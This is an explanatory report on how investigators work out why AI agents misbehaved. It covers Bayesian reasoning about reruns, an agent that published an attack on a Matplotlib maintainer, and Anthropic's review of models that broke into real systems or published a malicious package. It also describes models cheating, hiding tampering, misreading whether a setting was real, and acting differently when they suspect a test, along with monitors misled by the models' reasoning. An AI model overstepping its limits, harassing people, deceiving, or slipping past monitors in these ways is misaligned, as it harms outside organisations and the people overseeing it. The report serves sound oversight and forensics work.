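Suppose the company's investigators start with odds of 9 to 1, a 90% probability, that the agent made a mistake. They rerun the session with the server's name shown before each command, and the agent stops dropping the table. They estimate that this result had a 90% chance of happening if the agent had made a mistake and a 30% chance if it had knowingly broken the rule, because even an agent that knowingly breaks rules might hold back when the breach is more obvious. The result is three times as likely if the agent made a mistake, so the odds of a mistake rise to 27 to 1, a probability of about 96%.

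If the agent had kept dropping the table, the two chances would have been 10% and 70%, and the odds of a mistake would have fallen from 9:1 (90%) to 9:7 (about 56%). An investigator who expects a mistake would therefore learn more from a test result that points against one.

The same calculation shows why the absence of a cover-up is only weak evidence of a mistake. If an agent that knowingly broke the rule would hide it 20% of the time, there would be no cover-up after 80% of knowing violations and after nearly all mistakes. Finding no cover-up would therefore raise the odds in favor of a mistake only from 27 to 1 to about 34 to 1.

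A second test that also favoured a mistake by 3:1 would raise the odds from 27:1 to 81:1, but only if the two tests don't share a weakness. If the agent recognised both reruns as tests and behaved well for that reason, the second result would add almost nothing.

The result depends on the starting odds, which are a judgement. Published investigations have often found harmless explanations for alarming behaviour, which is a reason to start by treating a mistake as more likely than harmful intent. But many of those investigations used artificial tasks and models that are now old, and a capable model that meant harm would probably choose actions that look like mistakes. Investigators who started at even odds would reach only 3 to 1, or 75%, after the test with the server's name.

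The chances of each result are also guesses unless someone measures them. The company could do this by running the same test on two versions of the agent, one secretly instructed to break the rule and one tricked into confusing the databases. If both versions produce similar results, the test is unlikely to reveal much about the original session.

### What a valid rerun requires

All of this depends on recreating the session closely enough. A valid rerun needs:

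- the same model, with the same settings and hidden instructions
- the same input, including the tools, memory files, conversation history and any encrypted reasoning that the provider still accepts
- files and databases restored to their state before the session, which takes a snapshot as well as a transcript
- an unaltered version that produces the behaviour often enough to measure
- an altered version that differs in one respect, with someone reading the runs to check that the agent understood the change as intended

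Rare behaviour takes many runs to reproduce. If the agent drops the table in only one session in 200, the company needs about 600 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it once. Resuming the session partway through can help, because the drop may be much more likely after some earlier step. In a session of 32 steps, the company could resume several times from step 16, then try an earlier step if the drop is common or a later one if it is rare, halving the remaining range each time. About five rounds would find the step that made the drop likely, if a single step did. The original random choices would still be lost. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) cites a forensic study of an autonomous agent that identified this loss as a fundamental limit on reconstruction.

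Outside services also make a session hard to rerun. A website may have changed since the incident, and the company can't send real customers the same email 100 times. It can replay saved responses, but only until the agent makes a request that it didn't make in the original session, which is likely once the investigators have changed something. Another AI model can make up the missing responses, but an implausible response could alter the agent's behaviour or reveal that the setting is artificial.

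The provider may also have changed or withdrawn the model, and reruns on its successor are weak evidence about the session that dropped the table. The company should therefore run its tests soon after the incident and check which model it is testing. A provider that keeps old weights can run them later, and Anthropic has rerun incidents involving its own models.

An agent that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. *Investigating models for misalignment*, from the UK's AISI, describes an attempt to reduce this problem. AISI simulated the setting of a coding agent inside an AI company and tested Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5 in it. When AISI reran real tasks in the simulation, the models couldn't reliably tell them from the originals. When asked, they could still tell AISI's alignment tests from ordinary use, so the tasks themselves revealed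 that they were tests.

This is fairly good news for the company, because its reruns start from a real task. Its changes could still look suspicious to the model, especially an addition such as a sudden choice between a narrow and a broad review. Good behaviour in the reruns also may not rule out sabotage in other situations. AISI found no sabotage by the three models, but warned that a sophisticated model might attempt it only when confident of success.

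Noticing that a setting is artificial doesn't always change what a model does. In the investor-email experiment, Singh and colleagues found that Kimi K2.5 behaved nearly identically in runs where it wrote that it might be in a test and runs where it didn't. They distinguish a model that only notices it is in a simulation from one that works out what the test measures, since only the second can game it. Their comparison covers only suspicions the model wrote down.

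### Whether models have stable motives

The method assumes there is a motive to find. Kroiz and Singh point out in *How to design environments for understanding model motives* that many motives could plausibly lead to the same action. A more basic objection is that a model may have no lasting motives. One part of its computation could register that an action is wrong while another part produces the action anyway.

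*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) divides models' errors into bias, which is systematic, and variance, which is inconsistent. An agent that drops the production table in 95 of 100 identical runs has a systematic problem that may well have one explanation. If an agent usually does the task properly, but sometimes drops the table and sometimes deletes the wrong file, its errors are largely inconsistent, and looking for the motive behind one of them may be a waste of time.

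The secret-number experiment shows that the same model with the same prompt can be likely or unlikely to cheat, depending on how its reasoning happens to begin. Kimi K2.5 cheated in 6 of 99 runs. When Singh and colleagues had it continue from the first paragraph of its reasoning in one of those six, it cheated in 25 of 29 runs. That paragraph was mostly about the rules and limits of the task, and early reasoning of this kind was also associated with more cheating in Kimi K2 Thinking.

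Investigators can reply that a motive need only be a simple factor that helps predict what a model does across many situations, not a human-like desire or a single coherent goal. Kimi K2 Thinking's avoidance of effort qualifies because the amount of work predicted how often it took the shortcut. R1's wish to be consistent with its earlier self qualifies less clearly. It showed up with other reasons for tampering, such as preventing surveillance, but weakened considerably when the researchers deleted one sentence in which the earlier instance hoped that R1 would understand.

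Even on this modest view, some behaviour can't be explained by a simple factor. On the same test, whether DeepSeek v3.2 hid the tampering depended on particular combinations of who had done it and why, and the researchers doubted that they could predict its response to a new combination. If the company's agent behaved like that, there might be no clear answer to whether it knew it was breaking the rule. The company could still measure which changes to the database, the rule or the request made another dropped table less likely.

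## Two investigations compared, one from outside and one by the provider

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to Matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's maintainers, rejected it, and an 1,100-word attack on him then appeared on the agent's blog. Shambaugh tried to find out whether the agent had acted on its own or a person had told it to. He had no access to the agent's machine, its model or its operator.

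Later that year, Anthropic investigated four incidents in which its own models had broken into real organisations' systems. Although it had the transcripts, weights and training data, it couldn't determine what one of the models had believed.

### Who wrote the attack on Shambaugh?

Shambaugh (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, began with the account's public activity on GitHub, the site that hosts Matplotlib's code. The account had worked at regular intervals, day and night, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning. The attack appeared 8 hours into the 59-hour stretch. This pattern is good evidence that software was running the account, since people need sleep. Shambaugh considered it good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously, but an agent that someone had told to retaliate could have left the same pattern, because an operator can send a running agent an instruction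 at any time.

A plot of activity by time of day was even less useful. Much of the agent's activity was replies to other people, so the plot probably showed when American users were awake. Shambaugh gave little weight to the agent's self-report. The agent wrote that its guidance to stop arguing with maintainers came only after the incident, but it also seemed to say that it had deployed itself.

He asked whoever ran the agent to contact him, anonymously if they liked, because he wanted the history of its SOUL.md, the memory file that defines an OpenClaw agent's personality. To prove ownership, they would send him a unique key and post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This is a sound way to prove control of an account, but it can't show that the person's story is true.

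An operator came forward anonymously. The AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) is a copy of Shambaugh's later post about the operator's account. The operator called the agent a social experiment in contributing to scientific software, and claimed to have mostly sent it replies of five to ten words. They denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was published. Shambaugh quotes them as writing "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", presumably with a "not" missing. The operator didn't explain why they left the agent running for six days afterwards.

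Shambaugh then gave his odds for three explanations:

| Explanation | Odds | Some of the evidence he cites for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and posted the attack on its own | 75% | The speed of the research and writing, the AI-like style, the operator's denial, and the agent's later apology |
| The operator ordered or approved it | 20% | The operator is anonymous, could have messaged the agent at any point, and waited six days to come forward |
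| A person was posing as an AI | 5% | No agent had done this before, and one study estimated that people posing as bots produced 54% of activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents |

Most of the evidence from the posts' style and speed counts against the human impostor. The operator's post had spelling mistakes and curly apostrophes, as if someone had pasted it from a word processor, while the agent's posts had straight apostrophes and the usual marks of AI writing. But an agent acting on an order would write in the same style and at the same speed as one acting on its own. To tell those two explanations apart, Shambaugh had little more than the operator's denial, the agent's comments and the apology, which doesn't fit someone out to cause trouble. With the impostor ruled out, his odds are 75 to 20 in favor of autonomous action, or about 79%. That seems reasonable, but someone else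 could defend a much lower figure from the same evidence.

The SOUL.md file that the operator shared might explain the agent's behaviour. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down when it was right or let humans bully it. The file also had a rule against being an asshole, under the heading "The Only Real Rule", which the attack arguably broke.

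No outsider can verify this file. The agent's blog had carried the same text without the last several lines, but the operator could post to that blog, so the two copies aren't independent. Even if the file is genuine, it's unclear who wrote it. OpenClaw's default SOUL.md includes an invitation for the agent to edit it, and the operator didn't know when two of the more combative lines had appeared. Misspellings such as "1st ammendment" suggest that a person wrote some of it, while other lines read like AI writing. Shambaugh thought both had probably contributed.

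### The records that were missing

Shambaugh had no logs of the agent's activity beyond what it did on GitHub. Several other records, if they survived, could have settled most of the case:

- The harness transcript would show the operator's messages before the attack, including any that ordered or approved it.
- Dated versions of SOUL.md would show when each line appeared. Together with the transcript, they would show whether the agent had written it.
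- The provider's copy of the request that produced the attack would contain SOUL.md as the model received it, along with any of the operator's messages still in the context window.

The provider's copy would be the most convincing, because the operator could have altered the other two. But the operator had switched between models from several providers, so that no single company had a complete record. Each would have received only the requests sent to its own models.

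Harnesses usually resend the conversation so far, so the provider whose model wrote the attack may still have held the decisive request, but Shambaugh didn't know which provider that was. The provider's logs also wouldn't show how SOUL.md had changed while the agent was using another company's model, and they might lack an instruction the operator gave in an earlier session.

Reruns could have provided a little evidence about whether the operator ordered the retaliation. An investigator could give the published SOUL.md to new OpenClaw agents, reject their code and count how many retaliate. If almost none did, it would be more likely that the operator had ordered it. But the investigator would have to guess which model to use, and the file might be fake.

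Shambaugh argued that whether a person directed the attack matters less than many people think. Either harassment by agent is now easy to carry out and hard to trace, or an agent chose to attack a person who got in its way, and he considered neither good news. The answer does affect how much to blame the operator.

### How Anthropic found its incidents

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents during security exercises. In each exercise, a model had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target's machine. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the real internet accessible.

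Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had compromised outside systems, according to *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026). It soon found three incidents. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't detected the activity, according to *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (Axios, 2026). They might never have learned of it without the provider's records.

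The first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts. To disclose the incidents quickly, Anthropic relied on an AI agent's search, which missed a set of transcripts that also had internet access. Staff found these in August while preparing material for an outside review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. They contained a fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that contained them. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

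Finding the four known incidents is reassuring, but it isn't a hard test. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴), and Anthropic already knew about these four when it broadened the search.

### Testing what the models said they believed

In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures. Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. The evidence was that Claude regularly said so in its chain of thought. By September, Anthropic had concluded that this reasoning was biased and admitted that it should have avoided such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

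In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and real machines installed it. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly described the whole environment as simulated.

To find out whether Mythos 5 could have recognized that the system was real, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each tool result from the session, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. In its reasoning during the original session, the model clearly called the evidence real in only 1% of actions, treated it as simulated in 72%, and didn't address the question in 27%. The comparison is slightly unfair, because Anthropic asked the copies directly and nobody had asked the original. But when the original took a position, it almost always chose "simulated", so not being asked can't explain most of the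 gap.

Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model settled on its plan, it acknowledged that they might in up to about 88% of answers. By action 250 of nearly 1,900, it did so in about 15%. The rate fell close to zero after the harness first compacted the conversation, then jumped to about 40% after the second compaction. Asking at only one point could therefore have given a misleading result.

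The wording of the question also affected the answers. When Anthropic described the question as a private note that operators wouldn't read, the share of answers acknowledging harm rose from 13% to 27%. When the model conceded a small chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, the model withdrew the concession in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%.

The reruns are more informative because they measure what the model did. Anthropic edited the tool results to make it clearer that the systems were real, then let Mythos 5 continue. When it was about to commit to its plan, the model said the target might be real in about 88% of runs with the edits, compared with about 11% without them. But it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the edits. If it had acted mainly because it believed the systems were simulated, weakening that belief should have made it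 act less often.

The belief may still have played some part. Mythos 5 abandoned its original route in every run when a tool result stated outright that the host was live on the public internet, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Apparently, even a slight possibility that the target was fake was enough for the model to continue.

Anthropic also inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing in the input, but only 40% of the time after three more of its own turns. This is worrying for operators who rely on a memory file loaded at the start of a long session, and it fits the decline McMillan saw within sessions. However, these reruns started in the middle of an attack, so they may exaggerate the problem for ordinary work.

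Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It attacked a real company whose name was nearly identical to that of the exercise's fictional one, and its reasoning openly called the company real. Anthropic tested two explanations by changing the evidence:

| Change to the transcript | Runs in which Opus 4.7 acted on the real company's site |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A registration record showing a long-established business | 67% |
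| A banner on the site saying that access is not permitted | 23%, almost all of them only reading |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Opus 4.7 therefore seems to have understood that the company was real but wrongly believed it had permission. Its answers to questions were harder to interpret. 75% of the time, it said that it was authorised, but when Anthropic asked who had given the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's system, it always conceded that it had no permission. The more pointed question may have made it notice its mistake, or it may have given in to pressure.

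In the third incident, an unreleased research model broke into an unrelated organisation's systems after its assigned target shut down. It eventually recognised a real company's name and stopped. When Anthropic reran that moment, the model backed off within ten turns only 5.5% of the time, so the recorded session may have given too favourable an impression of its intentions.

Another rerun supports the more modest explanation that the model had probably carried on because it was trying to finish the exercise and saw no way out. When the instructions offered a way to end an impossible task without penalty, the model took it in every run within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

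Anthropic has examined the fourth incident less deeply. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its exercise, but the command failed because of another configuration mistake. The model tried to give up seven more times before the session ended. A plain action trace is enough to establish these events.

### What the weights and training data added

Anthropic could also look inside the models. One of its tools, a natural language autoencoder, turns a model's activations into a written description. Another, the template lens, scores how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a particular word.

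Mythos 5 explicitly referred to a simulated environment in 234 actions. In 44 of these (19%), the autoencoder's description contained a signal that the environment was real, but the model's surrounding text contained no such signal. The template lens found words such as "perhaps" slightly more often where the model called the environment simulated than in comparable text (11.6% of positions versus 8.2%).

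Both results suggest the model had doubts it didn't write down, but Anthropic calls the results inconclusive on their own. The autoencoder can produce false descriptions. It sometimes described the model as building a justification for continuing, but the model was writing a justification at the time, so the description may reflect either a hidden motive or just the text. The 19% is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the tool would give the same signal for a model that had no doubts.

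The training records were more useful in practice. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic had trained one version with tasks that reward a model for accepting a legitimate obstacle and one without them. It released the second, partly because employees found it much more usable. In a later experiment, a version trained with more of these tasks averaged about 2.8 on a 10-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic found no single root cause, but it now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake, a conclusion it could hardly have reached by questioning the model.

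More access didn't always improve monitoring. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions when it couldn't read the model's reasoning, but only about 1% when it could, because references to a simulation in the reasoning led it to classify the activity as allowed. For the research model, the same monitor caught the incident only because the model had written about the harm.

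Anthropic trusts chains of thought and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This is surprising after the mistake in July. For these incidents, the reruns look more convincing, though another Claude model had to make up tool results in the longer ones. All of the reruns also began partway through a session, so some of the bad behaviour may have continued what was already there.

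### Letting outsiders see the provider's records

Anthropic was investigating its own product, so a second opinion is worth having. It has signed an agreement for METR to investigate the four incidents independently. METR gets wide-ranging access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and both sides can agree to extend it.

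Anthropic also released the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can check its interpretation of the model's reasoning. Repeating the reruns would be harder. Anthropic found that the cybersecurity filters for Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 trigger within the first 7,000 tokens of each of the three main transcripts. Those filters would probably block a customer who reran one of these transcripts on a model that has them.

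In July, METR had set out what such an investigation needs, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Investigators should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

Investigators' access has varied a lot. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Two of the investigators work for METR and one for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts but could remove non-public information from their report. They could read what the main model had done, but they couldn't query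 it to test why.

In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied on much less information, a single Anthropic document. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. The same month, Anthropic gave METR researchers employee-level access to internal systems for safety reviews, according to *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026).

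An investigator with deeper access can't necessarily share more evidence with the public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns a different subject, how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that important evidence was missing. Readers know roughly where evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR about what it contains.

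All of these arrangements depend on the provider agreeing to give a particular organisation access. They offer little to someone like Shambaugh, who would have had to persuade an unidentified provider to search its logs for an anonymous customer.

### Is black-box access enough for an audit?

Casper and colleagues' case against relying on black-box access is that seeing a model's internals allows stronger tests and better explanations, while documents and training information let auditors examine how a company built the system. *Black box auditing is fine* (2024) is a reply by Cathy O'Neil, who audits algorithms for companies and regulators. She goes through five limits that they list:

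| Limit of black-box audits | O'Neil's reply |
|---|---|
| Auditors rely on rules of thumb to choose inputs and can miss strange behaviour | Auditors can use records of how the system treated real people |
| Auditors can't study the system's components separately | An audit should establish whether something is going wrong, not where |
| A system can pass the tests although its reasoning is flawed | The reasoning doesn't matter if the system consistently passes a good set of tests |
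| Explanations of the system's behaviour are often unreliable | True, so auditors should test for harm instead |
| The results give little help with fixing failures | True, but an auditor who also fixes the problems has a conflict of interest |

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as black-box. O'Neil uses all the historical data she can get, which regulators sometimes force companies to hand over. Casper and colleagues define the term more narrowly, so her audits often involve more access than the kind they criticise. Shambaugh had less access than either kind of audit involves. With a genuine transcript from the operator, he could probably have established whether anyone ordered the attack without seeing the model's internals.

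Anthropic's searches also support O'Neil. Anthropic looked through records of what the models had done, which is close to her method, and found intrusions that two of the victims had missed. Complete records seem to matter more than model weights for finding out whether harm occurred.

Her answer about consistently passing tests is less convincing for agents. A hospital's scoring algorithm will mostly score patients like those in the hospital's records, while an agent can face situations that nobody has tested. Anthropic found no sign in its pre-release tests that Mythos 5 would misbehave as severely as it did. None of the company's security exercises had combined mixed signals about whether the setting was real with a task that had no permitted solution. The failure to predict this is also awkward for Casper and colleagues, because Anthropic had full access to the model.

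O'Neil's division of labour between auditors and engineers also does not work when the question is about intent. Shambaugh already knew that something had gone wrong. He wanted to know whether the operator, the memory file or the model was responsible, which requires studying each one separately. O'Neil has a point about conflicts of interest, since the company that investigated Mythos 5 also built it and chose which version to release.

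The incidents only weakly support giving access to a model's weights and activations, since the interpretability results were the weakest evidence in Anthropic's assessment. They more strongly support sharing transcripts and training records. The most informative tests, the reruns with edited tool results, didn't require access to the weights. An outside investigator could run them with the original transcript, the same model, enough queries and an exemption from the safety filters. Some other reruns inserted sentences into the model's reasoning, which a customer can't do while the provider keeps that reasoning encrypted.
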